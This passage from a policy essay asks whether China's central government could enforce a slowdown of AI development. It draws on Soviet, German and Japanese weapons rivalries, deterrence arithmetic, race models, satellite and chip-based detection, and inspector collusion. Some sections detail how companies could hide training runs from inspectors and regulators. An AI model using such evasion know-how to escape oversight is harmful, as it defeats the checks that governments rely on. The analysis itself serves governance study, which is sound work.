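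Both accounts can be right, since a province can find a sensible role and still overbuild. It is less clear that Beijing caused the specialisation. Gregory and Hammond first write that central planning forces it on the western provinces, but later that the provinces with useful roles had no such instructions and followed their natural advantages. The later explanation seems stronger to me. Guizhou had cheap hydropower and a mild climate long before 2022, and it gave up little by not trying to build its own DeepSeek, whereas Hangzhou would lose a great deal if it had to hold DeepSeek back.

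The empty western centres coexist with a shortage of computing power. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that the company had long been somewhat short of it. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3% in 2025, less than it had planned, mainly because it couldn't buy enough advanced chips. A half-empty data centre with the wrong chips or a slow connection is little help to Tencent. Centres with the right equipment do attract customers. A local official in Hami told Xinhua that three clients were competing for the computing power of a single server company.

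Better connections could make more of this capacity useful. Fang Lei, whose company sells computing power, told the China Securities Journal that a developer of large models can now rent capacity from suppliers in two places and use it as one system over a fast private network.

Two groups of local governments could weaken a slowdown. Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen host the developers, and the central government could watch four cities far more easily than 31 provinces. But these cities are rich and well connected, and their officials might shield the companies they had spent years attracting. The western provinces host few developers but have computing power to sell. If Hangzhou enforced a limit strictly, a company could try to rent chips in Xinjiang or Inner Mongolia, where officials badly want customers and would have little reason to ask what the chips were for.

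The national computing network could help Beijing close that gap. If more training ran through a system that the planning commission coordinated, the commission might see which companies were using unusually large amounts of computing power, and where. But it would need figures from the data centres themselves, and the servers that local officials arranged to buy to get around the national rules are among the most likely to be missing from those figures.

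## Did internal rivalry speed up or slow down past weapons and space programmes?

In the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, rival organisations competed to build moon rockets, missiles and atomic bombs. Their rivalry sped up some of these projects and badly delayed others. Competition over AI among Chinese ministries, companies and provinces therefore may not make the work go faster.

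### The Soviet moon programme

The Soviet Union developed its rockets in design bureaus, state organisations each led by a powerful chief designer. Four of these chief designers wanted a large part in sending cosmonauts to the moon.

| Chief designer | Known for | Proposal for the moon |
|---|---|---|
| Sergei Korolev | Sputnik and the first intercontinental missile | The giant N1 rocket, to land a cosmonaut |
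| Valentin Glushko | The engines of most large Soviet rockets | His own type of engine for any moon rocket |
| Vladimir Chelomei | Missiles and military satellites | A flight round the moon by one cosmonaut, without landing |
| Mikhail Yangel | Nuclear missiles | The R-56, a competitor to the N1 |

The four bureaus were state-owned but behaved much like American arms companies bidding for contracts, according to *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014). They exaggerated what their designs could do and how soon, and each claimed that it alone could match the Americans. The officials on the Military-Industrial Commission, who had to choose between the designs, knew about missiles but had little idea how to judge a plan for a spaceship. They were also afraid of offending the designers' patrons. Yangel's bureau was in Dnepropetrovsk, where Leonid Brezhnev had been regional Party secretary, and Nikita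 Khrushchev's son Sergei worked for Chelomei. So the commission often approved several projects for the same job. A history on the Federation of American Scientists website adds that rival bureaus built hardware before the leadership decided which craft would fly.

The worst quarrel was over engines. Korolev wanted the N1 to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which lifts more weight and isn't toxic. But liquid oxygen boils away unless it stays extremely cold, so a missile that uses it can't stand fuelled and ready. Early versions of Korolev's own R-7 missile took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch. Glushko preferred poisonous, less efficient propellants that could sit in a missile for long periods, as the armed forces wanted. The two men also had a painful history. They were forced to denounce each other during Stalin's terror in the 1930s, and both went to the Gulag.

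In July 1962 Khrushchev had a commission of scientists, engineers and officers examine the project for two weeks. Each side brought its own cost estimates, which differed wildly, and its own account of what the Americans were doing. Glushko said the Americans were urgently switching to his kind of propellant, while Korolev said 95% of their engine work used liquid oxygen. The commission unanimously backed Korolev.

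Glushko refused to build the engines anyway. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house to reconcile them, but failed. Glushko could refuse because he made the engines for the country's nuclear missiles, so the military kept paying him whatever he did about the moon programme. Korolev had to turn to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

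Glushko kept campaigning against the N1 for years. He offered his engines to Yangel for a rival rocket, and later joined Chelomei in proposing another. More than 500 organisations were already working on the N1, but the government also funded the project with Chelomei and did not drop it until 1968.

Meanwhile the Soviet leadership took more than three years to respond to the goal of a moon landing that President Kennedy set in May 1961, according to *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000). In June 1963 Korolev told Khrushchev that a landing would cost 10 to 12 billion rubles. Khrushchev, who was facing food shortages, said he would think about it. That autumn he seriously considered Kennedy's offer of a joint expedition, but Kennedy died before Khrushchev had answered.

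In March 1964 Khrushchev finally promised Korolev that he would back a moon landing. Yangel lost his R-56 project in June. A decree in August gave Korolev the landing, with a target of 1967 or 1968, and gave Chelomei the flight round the moon. This still left two programmes with different rockets and different spacecraft. In 1965, after more than a year of work on Chelomei's spacecraft, officials found that it was far behind schedule and cancelled it. They replaced it with a spacecraft from Korolev's bureau, to be launched on Chelomei's rocket, but kept this project separate from the landing.

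In later chapters of the history, which NASA published, Siddiqi argues that combining the two programmes would probably have been more effective, and that the leadership had a brief chance to do so in mid-1965. It passed up the chance because it wanted a flight round the moon for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution in November 1967, but no cosmonaut ever flew round the moon.

Rivalry did the most damage to the N1, the Soviet moon rocket. Glushko's missile engines took up most of the country's best test site, so Kuznetsov, who designed the N1's engines, got access late and on poor terms. To save time and money, the programme never built a stand for test-firing the whole 30-engine first stage before launch. All four flights between 1969 and 1972 failed. The second came on 3 July 1969, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed on the moon, and destroyed one of the two launch pads, according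 to Smithsonian Magazine.

Siddiqi counts the chaos among the designers as one of the key reasons for the N1's failure, and the evidence for this is strong. But the project was also underfunded. The generals saw no use for a moon rocket, and in 1964 the defence ministry cut that year's money for the launch site from 11 million rubles to 4 million. Even a united team might well have lost the moon race after starting three years late on such a budget.

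The Soviet atomic bomb project is a useful comparison because it succeeded in 1949 and had no domestic competitor until the late 1950s. But it also had almost limitless resources and spies who supplied American designs, so its success can't be attributed to the lack of a rival.

### Competing offices under Hitler

Hitler disliked paperwork and often left disputes between his subordinates unsettled. From the 1960s, historians such as Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen argued that his state was a "polycracy", in which overlapping offices fought each other for authority. Ministries, the Nazi Party, the armed services and the SS could all claim the same task.

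Ian Kershaw later explained that such a state kept moving in one direction because ambitious people guessed what Hitler would want and did it unasked. He called this "working towards the Führer", a phrase from a 1934 speech in which a Nazi agriculture official told his audience not to wait for orders. People who guessed well gained Hitler's support. In Mommsen's view, policy became more and more extreme because each office tried to outdo the others.

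Other historians, including Karl Dietrich Bracher, replied that Hitler encouraged the confusion on purpose, since rivals who couldn't settle a dispute had to bring it to him. The two views are hard to separate, because a ruler who benefits from a quarrel has little reason to stop it, whether or not he started it. Most of the debate is about Nazi politics and the persecution of the Jews, but several weapons projects fit the pattern.

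The German army had worked on large rockets since 1932, and its engineers at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, developed the missile that became the V-2. The programme's priority for steel and skilled workers depended on Hitler, whose interest came and went. Other offices could exploit this. In 1940 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, pressed the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun to join the SS. According to an interview published by the National WWII Museum, von Braun's army superior, Walter Dornberger, advised him not to cause trouble by refusing, because the programme was having difficulty getting priority from Hitler.

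In June 1942 the air force, which had a test site next door, approved its own missile, the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft. It was much slower than the V-2 and far cheaper, with a warhead of similar size. Senior officials watched trials of both weapons in May 1943. The V-1s performed badly that day, but the officials recommended building both. On 7 July, Dornberger and von Braun showed Hitler a film of a successful V-2 launch, and he was enthralled, according to Neufeld in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*.

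The air force's V-1s began to hit London in June 1944 and the army's V-2s in September. The air force took two years from approval to attack, while the army took twelve from its first experiments. In this case rivalry probably sped things up, since without the V-1 London might not have come under missile attack until the autumn.

The rivalry meant that the army and the Luftwaffe drew on the same shrinking supply of workers and materials, and that the army had to rush the V-2 into production before it was ready. Neither the V-2 nor the Luftwaffe's V-1 changed the course of the war. German factories had already lost many of their skilled workers to the Eastern Front and relied more and more on forced labour. Thousands of concentration camp prisoners supplied by the SS died making the V-2. By the autumn of 1944, an SS general was also in charge of firing the missiles.

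German nuclear research was even more divided. The army took charge of it in 1939, but decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to matter and handed most of the work to a civilian research council. Kurt Diebner, an army physicist, and Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most famous physicist, ran separate reactor experiments. The postal minister, Wilhelm Ohnesorge, had a large research budget and wanted to impress Hitler, so he funded a third effort at the inventor Manfred von Ardenne's private laboratory in Berlin. Fritz Houtermans, a physicist there, explained in a 1941 report how a reactor could make a new explosive element, now called plutonium, but the report had little effect on the other groups.

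By the last winter of the war, the split between Germany's nuclear research teams may have been keeping them from a working reactor. Heisenberg's team hung 664 uranium cubes in heavy water in a cave at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, but didn't have enough uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Diebner's team had about 400 other cubes. Together they might have had enough uranium, though they would probably have needed more heavy water too. Fear that the Americans would get a bomb first hadn't united the teams, even though nobody in Germany felt it more than Heisenberg, according to Plokhy in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

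Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been years away from a bomb. The army's 1942 decision to keep the effort small did far more to prevent a German bomb than the quarrels among the physicists did.

### Two atomic projects in Japan

In imperial Japan the army and the navy each answered directly to the emperor, who seldom overruled either. The prime minister couldn't give orders to both. The two services distrusted each other so much that they bought separate licences to build the same German aircraft engine, and the army built its own submarines. After the navy lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942, it gave the emperor the true figures but for a time let the army believe that the fleet was in good condition.

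Their atomic research followed the same pattern. The army backed Yoshio Nishina, a physicist at the Riken institute in Tokyo. He tried to separate the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs by passing a uranium gas between a hot wall and a cold one, so that the lighter atoms would collect at one end.

The navy first set up a committee chaired by Nishina, which concluded in early 1943 that a bomb was possible but that not even the United States could make one in time for the war. The navy's technical research branch turned to radar, but another part of the navy paid for a second project, under Bunsaku Arakatsu in Kyoto. He planned to separate uranium in a centrifuge, a fast-spinning drum.

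Few records of Japan's wartime bomb work survive. *The Kuroda Papers* (Rider, Hehl and Injerd, 2017) translates notes of four meetings on the bomb between July 1943 and November 1944, and warns that even those dates may be wrong. By one account, an army general asked Nishina late in the war why he couldn't use ten kilograms of ordinary explosive if a bomb needed ten kilograms of uranium. Nishina's apparatus never produced useful amounts of enriched uranium, and an American air raid destroyed it in April 1945. Arakatsu's centrifuge was unfinished when Japan surrendered.

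Trying two methods was sensible. The American bomb project tried several at once, but it had one director, General Leslie Groves, who could move money and people to whatever worked. Nobody in Japan could do that. Still, rivalry explains little of the failure. Japan lacked the uranium and the industry to build a bomb, and merging two small laboratories would not have provided either. *Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki, 2005) also considers the scientists' motives and performance, and the support they received.

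### What decides whether rivalry helps?

Whether it helps to split a budget between rival teams depends largely on how far each team's chance of success falls when it gets only half the resources. Suppose one team with a full budget has a 60% chance of success. If two teams share the money and each has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, provided their failures are unrelated, so splitting the money helps slightly. But if half a budget cuts each team's chance to 20%, the combined chance is only 36%.

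The V-1 was cheap enough that Germany could build it alongside the V-2. The N1 was so expensive that any money or test time that went to other projects set it back badly. A reactor is an extreme case, because it doesn't work at all below a certain amount of uranium. Frontier AI's costs are probably closer to the N1's, but half the chips would still be enough to train a useful model. Rivalry between Chinese developers may therefore waste a lot of compute without stopping any of them.

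Rivalry also affected what the rulers knew. Korolev needed military money for the N1, so he proposed military uses for the rocket, including launching a belt of hundreds of satellites. He admitted in a letter that some of his proposals might seem "somewhat fantastic". Glushko had a reason to expose the N1's weaknesses. After one of Kuznetsov's engines failed a test, Glushko wrote to the government that the engine was "not fit for work". The warning was real, but it came from a man who had wanted the contract himself, and officials had no independent experts to tell them how seriously to take it.

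The Military-Industrial Commission tried to fix this in 1966 by requiring designers to circulate a detailed technical plan for a new weapon before they took the idea to the top leaders. According to an official history, the rule cut a good deal of waste. But it came too late for the N1, and in the late 1960s Chelomei and Yangel still fought over the next generation of nuclear missiles so fiercely that Russians call the episode the "little civil war".

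### Rivalry a ruler wants and rivalry he can't stop

Soviet leaders wanted some of this competition. They often asked two bureaus to design the same missile in case one design failed, much as rulers divide their armed forces to guard against coups. Such a contest works only if the ruler can pick a winner and make the loser stop. Brezhnev was unwilling to choose between Chelomei and Yangel, so he spent billions of rubles on similar missiles from both.

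Khrushchev chose between Korolev and Glushko, or at least let his commission choose, but the loser refused to cooperate, which nobody in Moscow had planned. Japan was worse off, because no one below the emperor had the authority to choose between the army and the navy. Hitler could have ordered an end to the contest between the V-1 and the V-2 but did not want to. He seems to have cared too little about nuclear research to notice that it was divided.

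Glushko is the most worrying example for anyone who hopes an autocrat could control the pace of AI. He had a skill the state couldn't easily replace and a powerful customer who wanted his other work, so he didn't need an army or a faction in the Politburo. The leaders of China's best AI companies may have the same two advantages.

### None of these rulers wanted to slow down

These cases can't show whether an order to hold back a technology because it was dangerous would have worked, since none of the rivals faced one. All the leaders wanted results quickly once they had approved the projects, and so did the people working for them. The rivals disobeyed over which design to use or who should build it.

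Khrushchev before 1964 comes closest to a ruler who wanted to slow down, because he didn't want to race for the moon, though he was worried about the cost. His son Sergei told Siddiqi that Khrushchev resisted Korolev for a long time, but that eventually all the chief designers pressed him and promised to do it for much less than the Americans were spending. Sergei worked for one of Korolev's competitors, so he isn't neutral, but Korolev's own letters show how hard he lobbied. Contrary to the single-ruler argument, the pressure at home to hurry came from engineers who had no ambition to replace Khrushchev, but wanted funding and used the American programme to get it.

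The leadership suspended the N1 programme in 1974 and put Glushko in charge of Korolev's old organisation. He promptly proposed a series of giant rockets that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen. Kuznetsov's engineers kept improving their N1 engines even though the programme had stopped. Kuznetsov's managers stored 150 of the engines for nearly twenty years, and in 2013 two of them helped to launch an American rocket. An AI company that had to abandon a model could similarly keep its weights on a few hard drives.

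## When would an order to slow AI work be obeyed?

A company that Beijing had told to slow its AI work would weigh its gain from carrying on in secret, *g*, against the chance that officials would catch it, *p*, and its loss if they did, *F*. If the company went by the average outcome, it would obey when *pF* was at least as large as *g*.

Suppose carrying on is worth 100 and the penalty is 400. The chance of being penalized, *p*, then has to reach 0.25 for the expected penalty to match the gain from carrying on. If local officials cover up half of the violations that inspectors find, inspectors have to catch twice as many violators to keep *p* at 0.25.

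A successful order can also make disobedience more tempting. A company that carries on after its rivals have stopped can take their customers and build a lead they would otherwise have closed within months. Suppose this raises the prize to 300.

| Are rivals still racing? | Do officials cover up half the cases? | Gain from carrying on | Share of violators that inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
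| Yes | No | 100 | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 50% |
| No | No | 300 | 75% |
| No | Yes | 300 | No rate is enough |

In the last case, even a company that inspectors are certain to catch has only a 50% chance of losing 400. Its average loss is 200, which is less than the prize of 300. To deter it, the centre would have to raise the penalty to 600 and inspectors would have to catch every violator.

These figures assume that the company keeps its gain after officials catch it. If officials could take the gain away, the last row would become merely very hard, with a required rate of about 86%. But an AI model is difficult to confiscate. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that the weights of the top open models fit on one hard drive, at about a terabyte. Training also routinely produces many copies, and nobody yet knows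 how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. The centre would therefore do much better to stop a forbidden model before anyone trains it.

It is also less likely that every company will obey when there are more companies. If ten companies each have a 95% chance of obeying, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the chance that all ten obey to reach 95%, each company would need about a 99.5% chance of obeying.

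In reality the companies' decisions wouldn't be independent, because they would all be watching the same signals from Xi. That makes it more likely that all ten obey, but also more likely that several disobey at once. Nine obedient companies out of ten would be a success if Beijing only wanted slower progress on average, but a single violator could defeat an order meant to keep anyone from training a particular kind of dangerous model.

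### Would Beijing ruin its best company?

The penalty deters a company only if the company expects Beijing to impose it. Suppose Beijing threatens to close any developer that breaks the order, and the country's best developer breaks it. Closing that developer would give the Americans an advantage and waste the money of the state investors who backed it. If the company thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that Beijing would follow through, a penalty of 400 is worth about 133. Inspectors then have to catch 75% of violators even when the prize for breaking the order is only 100. Valentin Glushko had similar protection when he refused to build engines for the Soviet moon rocket, since Moscow couldn't punish him without endangering its missiles.

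The threat of punishment also weakens as more companies ignore the order. Beijing could severely punish one leading developer, but could hardly do the same to six. A company that expects others to break the order therefore has less to fear from breaking it too, so the same rules could lead to near-total obedience or near-total disobedience. How Beijing treated the first violator would strongly affect which of these happened.

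The penalty would arguably be credible after all. Barnett, writing about agreements between states, suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish others for breaking the rules. The same reasoning applies within a state if the ruler is frightened of the technology, but less so if the ruler ordered the slowdown as a precaution and isn't sure it was needed.

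Beijing can also punish founders and managers while leaving the engineers and data centres in place. Such penalties do the state much less harm than closing a company does, so managers have more reason to believe it will impose them. An autocrat can do this more easily than a government that has to persuade a court.

Beijing could also reduce the gain from disobeying. Halving that gain, *g*, has the same effect as doubling the penalty, *F*, and doesn't require companies to believe a threat. Under the scheme Barnett considers, companies could keep running and selling their existing models, so they would lose only the profits from future ones. That would suit Tencent, which sells access to other developers' models, better than a founder who wants to build AGI.

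### Companies that want someone to stop them

Some companies might race only because the others do. Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, described a similar problem in professional ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury, one player told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. He said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. One of Green's teammates said he would start wearing a helmet but didn't do so. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots.

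A company in the same position might gain 100 by racing while its rivals race, but lose 50 by racing once they had stopped, because it would be paying for risky and expensive training runs that it no longer needed. If it believed an order would bind everyone, it would obey without any threat of a penalty, and might even lobby for the order.

Sen (1967) named the two cases in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*. In the isolation paradox, each party does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, so the agreement needs enforcement. In the assurance problem, each party would prefer to keep the agreement if sure that the others would too, so it needs only trust.

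Asking companies whether they want a binding rule doesn't tell the two cases apart. A company in an isolation paradox would also vote for a rule that bound everybody, because it would rather have all stop than all race, but it would then try to cheat. The hockey players don't fit neatly into either case, since many of them believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage.

A better test is how the advantage of ignoring the restriction changes as more people obey it. Schelling graphed two cases. In one, the advantage grows with each person who obeys, so the order becomes harder to enforce. In the other, the advantage shrinks, so a smaller penalty is enough to keep people obeying. If it shrinks so far that ignoring the restriction becomes a loss, the problem is one of assurance, because people will obey if they expect enough others to do so.

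The most useful evidence of an AI company's motives would be how it responds when a competitor pauses. A company that speeds up to take the competitor's customers is racing to win, whereas one that uses the time to cut its own spending was probably racing out of fear. Its attitude to inspection would also be informative. A company that wants everyone to stop should welcome inspectors into its own offices, because inspections would convince its rivals that it has stopped. A company that hopes to keep racing after the others stop would praise the order in public but argue for light inspections.

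China probably has some companies that would be tempted to defy an order to slow AI work and others that might welcome it. DeepSeek and the other developers that have named AGI as a goal could each gain a great deal from being the only one still working on it. Baidu and Tencent haven't made AGI a main aim and might be relieved to spend less on training. The central government would then have to enforce the order mainly against a few committed companies. If it failed, the less committed ones would start racing again.

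An order that applied only in China also wouldn't bind American companies. In Schelling's example, whaling boats that agree to limit their catch gain nothing, however many they are, if enough other boats keep whaling without limit. A national order would reassure a Chinese company that mostly fears DeepSeek, but not one that mostly fears OpenAI.

Even a company that wants to obey needs to see that others are obeying. Schelling notes that some choices are hard to observe, and that people can't reveal a few of them even when they want to. For example, a developer that has given up a line of secret research has nothing to show its rivals. Inspection therefore also matters in the assurance problem, where its purpose is to reassure companies that others are obeying.

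### Does it matter how many teams are racing?

A company can also obey an order half-heartedly, by continuing the permitted work but skimping on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team decides how careful to be.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth zero to everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

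In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* times *e*. On the other side, the team was going to win one time in *n* anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and each of those wins has now become riskier by ε. The team stops cutting when the two effects balance:

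*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and *e* both set to 1, a single team takes no risks. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 87.5% with eight. It grows with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

In this version, how careful the teams are depends only on their enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.1 are as careful as one team. A ruler who couldn't reduce the number of companies could try to make losing matter less to them, for example by guaranteeing all of them a share of the winner's profits. Alibaba's stakes in smaller developers ought to have some of this effect, but they haven't stopped the price war.

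Having more teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. When cutting corners on safety brings a big advantage (μ = 1, with an enmity of 0.5), the formulas give a 56% chance of disaster with two teams and 72% with five. When skill matters far more (μ = 6), the chance is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. So having fewer companies makes the race safer mainly where cutting corners on safety saves a lot of time.

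Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, and μ and *e* both at 1, the chance rises from 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability to 67% when everybody knows everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. China's developers publish much of their research and hire each other's staff, so they know a good deal about one another.

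A government that wants to slow AI therefore needs to show reluctant companies that their rivals have stopped without revealing how close those rivals are, because that knowledge would make every company less careful. It could collect confidential reports on what models can do and publish only whether each company had passed its inspection.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't have a single country in mind. A ruler can lower the risk only so far by reducing the number of teams at home, because foreign teams would still be racing. Suppose eight Chinese and four American teams are racing, again with μ and *e* at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. The formula gives a 92% chance of disaster. If China merged its eight teams into one, leaving five in total, the chance would still be 80%.

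These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that one team wins the race permanently, whereas leads among Chinese developers have lasted months. It also includes no government above the teams. A ruler who could enforce a minimum level of safety would change the result, but his ability to enforce it would again depend on what he can observe.

### What can Beijing see?

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to find. One H100 chip uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Such a site needs large power lines and gives off enough heat to be noticeable from above.

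*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings, and the chance of finding one drops sharply. The estimate rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Deliberate concealment could also keep larger sites from being detected.

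Koopmanschap and Barten asked what other countries could find, and Beijing has more options than those countries do. It can send inspectors into any building in China and ask a state-owned power company for its records. So Beijing should be more likely than a foreign government to find a data centre of any given size.

Many chips can also be traced. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It could place another 1.12 million in China but could not link them to particular companies. Beijing could order its companies to declare their chips. But smuggled chips are often missing from sales and financial records, Barnett notes, and American export controls have given Chinese buyers a reason to use smugglers. A company that bought chips this way might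 not want to declare them even to Beijing, in case the US government found out.

Product releases are public, so an order not to release models above a certain level would be fairly easy to enforce. An order to slow research would be much harder to enforce, because most of that research produces nothing that outsiders see.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much AI companies spend on the final training runs of the models they release, using documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before their share sales and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

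| Company | Spending on compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The margins of error are wide, and some of this work also uses a lot of chips at once. But a rule that covered only final training runs would not cover most of the research budget. Inspectors who measured a data centre's electricity use could tell how hard the chips were working, but not whether they were running an experiment or answering customers' questions.

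Officials would find it even harder to see how a company uses a model internally. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it, according to Barnett. This matters most if the model is good at AI research, because the company could then speed up its work without another large training run. Barnett concludes that governments should restrain training because restraining use is so much harder.

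Research ideas leave the fewest physical traces, so the best way for inspectors to learn about them is to talk to researchers, which they could do regularly. So few people can advance the frontier that colleagues would probably notice if several disappeared into a secret project. These interviews would reveal far less if AI systems took over much of the research.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways of checking work that uses thousands of chips for several months:

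- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence work

Much of the technology for the first three doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. Beijing could start on the other three with little preparation. If each of those had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have about a 66% chance. That would deter a company with a prize of 100, but not quite one with a prize of 300.

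### A limit that weakens with time

A limit on computing power also becomes less effective each year, because developers learn to get the same performance from fewer chips. The computing power needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of roughly two to six a year, according to a 2024 estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, about the number at the smallest site that satellites find reliably. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, about 1,100 chips would be enough after two years. Beijing would then have to inspect many more buildings to keep *p* the same.

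The decline might be slower if Beijing limited large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with computing power. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If most progress is like that, developers confined to small clusters would gain much less from new methods than the headline rate suggests. This finding depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments, though, and a new method that worked well at small scale would undo the protection.

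All of this favours an early order. Barnett expects chips to spread, methods to improve and AI companies to gain political influence. He argues that nobody will be able to tell in advance when restraint will become impossible. An autocrat would face the same trends, but the earlier he acted, the less evidence of danger he could show.

### Why would an inspector keep quiet?

A discovery raises *p* only if it reaches someone who will act on it. Jean Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) adds a supervisor to the usual pair of principal and agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent that the principal wants. He can't forge evidence, but he can hide it, and the agent may be willing to pay him to hide it.

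The principal can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for the evidence with at least as much as the agent could offer him to hide it. Suppose an inspector finds a forbidden training run, and the company faces a penalty of 400. The company would pay him up to 400 to stay silent, so the centre would have to promise him at least 400 to be sure of his report.

This makes heavy penalties less useful than they look. If the centre doubles the penalty to 800, an honest inspector becomes twice as strong a deterrent, but the value of his silence to the company also doubles. Unless the centre raises his reward too, fewer violations may be reported to Beijing.

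In a Chinese city, the company might not have to offer officials anything for their silence. If the city has invested in the company and depends on its taxes, reporting it would hurt the officials' own budget. A reward for honesty would have to cover that loss as well. It would also have to compete with the career benefit of a false report, which the evidence on the one-child policy suggested can help a mayor as much as real enforcement.

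A supervisor can also take payment to stop looking for evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this case. It is harder to punish, because no false report exists and the official can say that he was busy. The paper finds that the principal can ignore the problem when supervision is likely to produce evidence with little effort. That condition holds for checking a large data centre's electricity use, but not for working out what a few hundred researchers are doing.

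Beijing could try to bypass local officials. It could send inspectors from elsewhere and move them often, or have meters in data centres send readings directly to the capital, as it has done with automated pollution monitors. It could also pay a company's own engineers to report violations, and the company's rivals would have reason to report them without being paid. But if all these reports went to the same city office, the three methods in the earlier example would no longer be independent, because one official protecting the company could suppress them all. Separate channels also help only if the people running them are honest, and Xi couldn't count on that in the army.

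### How a slowdown treaty could fail inside China

An order to slow AI might come from an international agreement. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year ban on the most powerful models. Under the plan, national regulators would be independent of politicians and could stop training runs, withdraw licences and dissolve companies. One critic identified four ways the plan could fail in Chinese politics.

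The first is that China has no independent regulators of this kind. A regulator under pressure from ministers, provinces and companies might make one small concession after another until it was helping a company hide its work. The critic therefore looks for competence and outside inspection instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where Chinese agencies work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is encouraging for large data centres, which are as hard to move as reactors. But China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which of its facilities the agency may inspect. An AI treaty on those terms wouldn't reassure anyone about the sites China chose to exclude.

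Local governments are the second weak point, as one would expect from Tirole's model. The suggested remedy is for the treaty body to offer local offices equipment and training, which would also let it monitor their work, while Beijing keeps control of enforcement. Local officials would probably realize that they were being monitored, but they might find it hard to refuse help that Beijing had approved.

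The third problem is that companies could satisfy the rules on paper while continuing the forbidden work. The critic recommends security features in chips and technical records of training, and suggests that the Party committees inside companies could help with enforcement. The committees would be close to the work, but their members usually work for the company and would have a lot to lose from reporting honestly.

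Finally, China's leaders might decide to leave the treaty, and they would have less to lose by leaving if China no longer depended on foreign chips. The critic would offer China prestige, access to markets and a share of the benefits of advanced AI from the start. If companies expected Beijing to leave in a few years, they would have reason to keep their teams and plans ready, and perhaps to start early.

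Another researcher, who has studied Chinese AI regulation, is more hopeful about the regulators. They already make companies filter their training data and test their chatbots for 31 content risks before release. The researcher argues that if they can enforce rules that strict, they can also make companies write safety policies and test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

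That argument is persuasive for rules about what companies must do before releasing a model. Regulators have the staff and legal powers to demand tests and are used to doing so, and companies that want to reach the public have to deal with them anyway. *p* is high because an official can type a forbidden question into a chatbot and read the answer. The gain from disobeying is also small, since a company that complies gets access to the whole Chinese market. A company that secretly kept training a more capable model would have much more to gain, and officials would have no public chatbot to test.

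## What happened when Beijing ordered other industries to stop?

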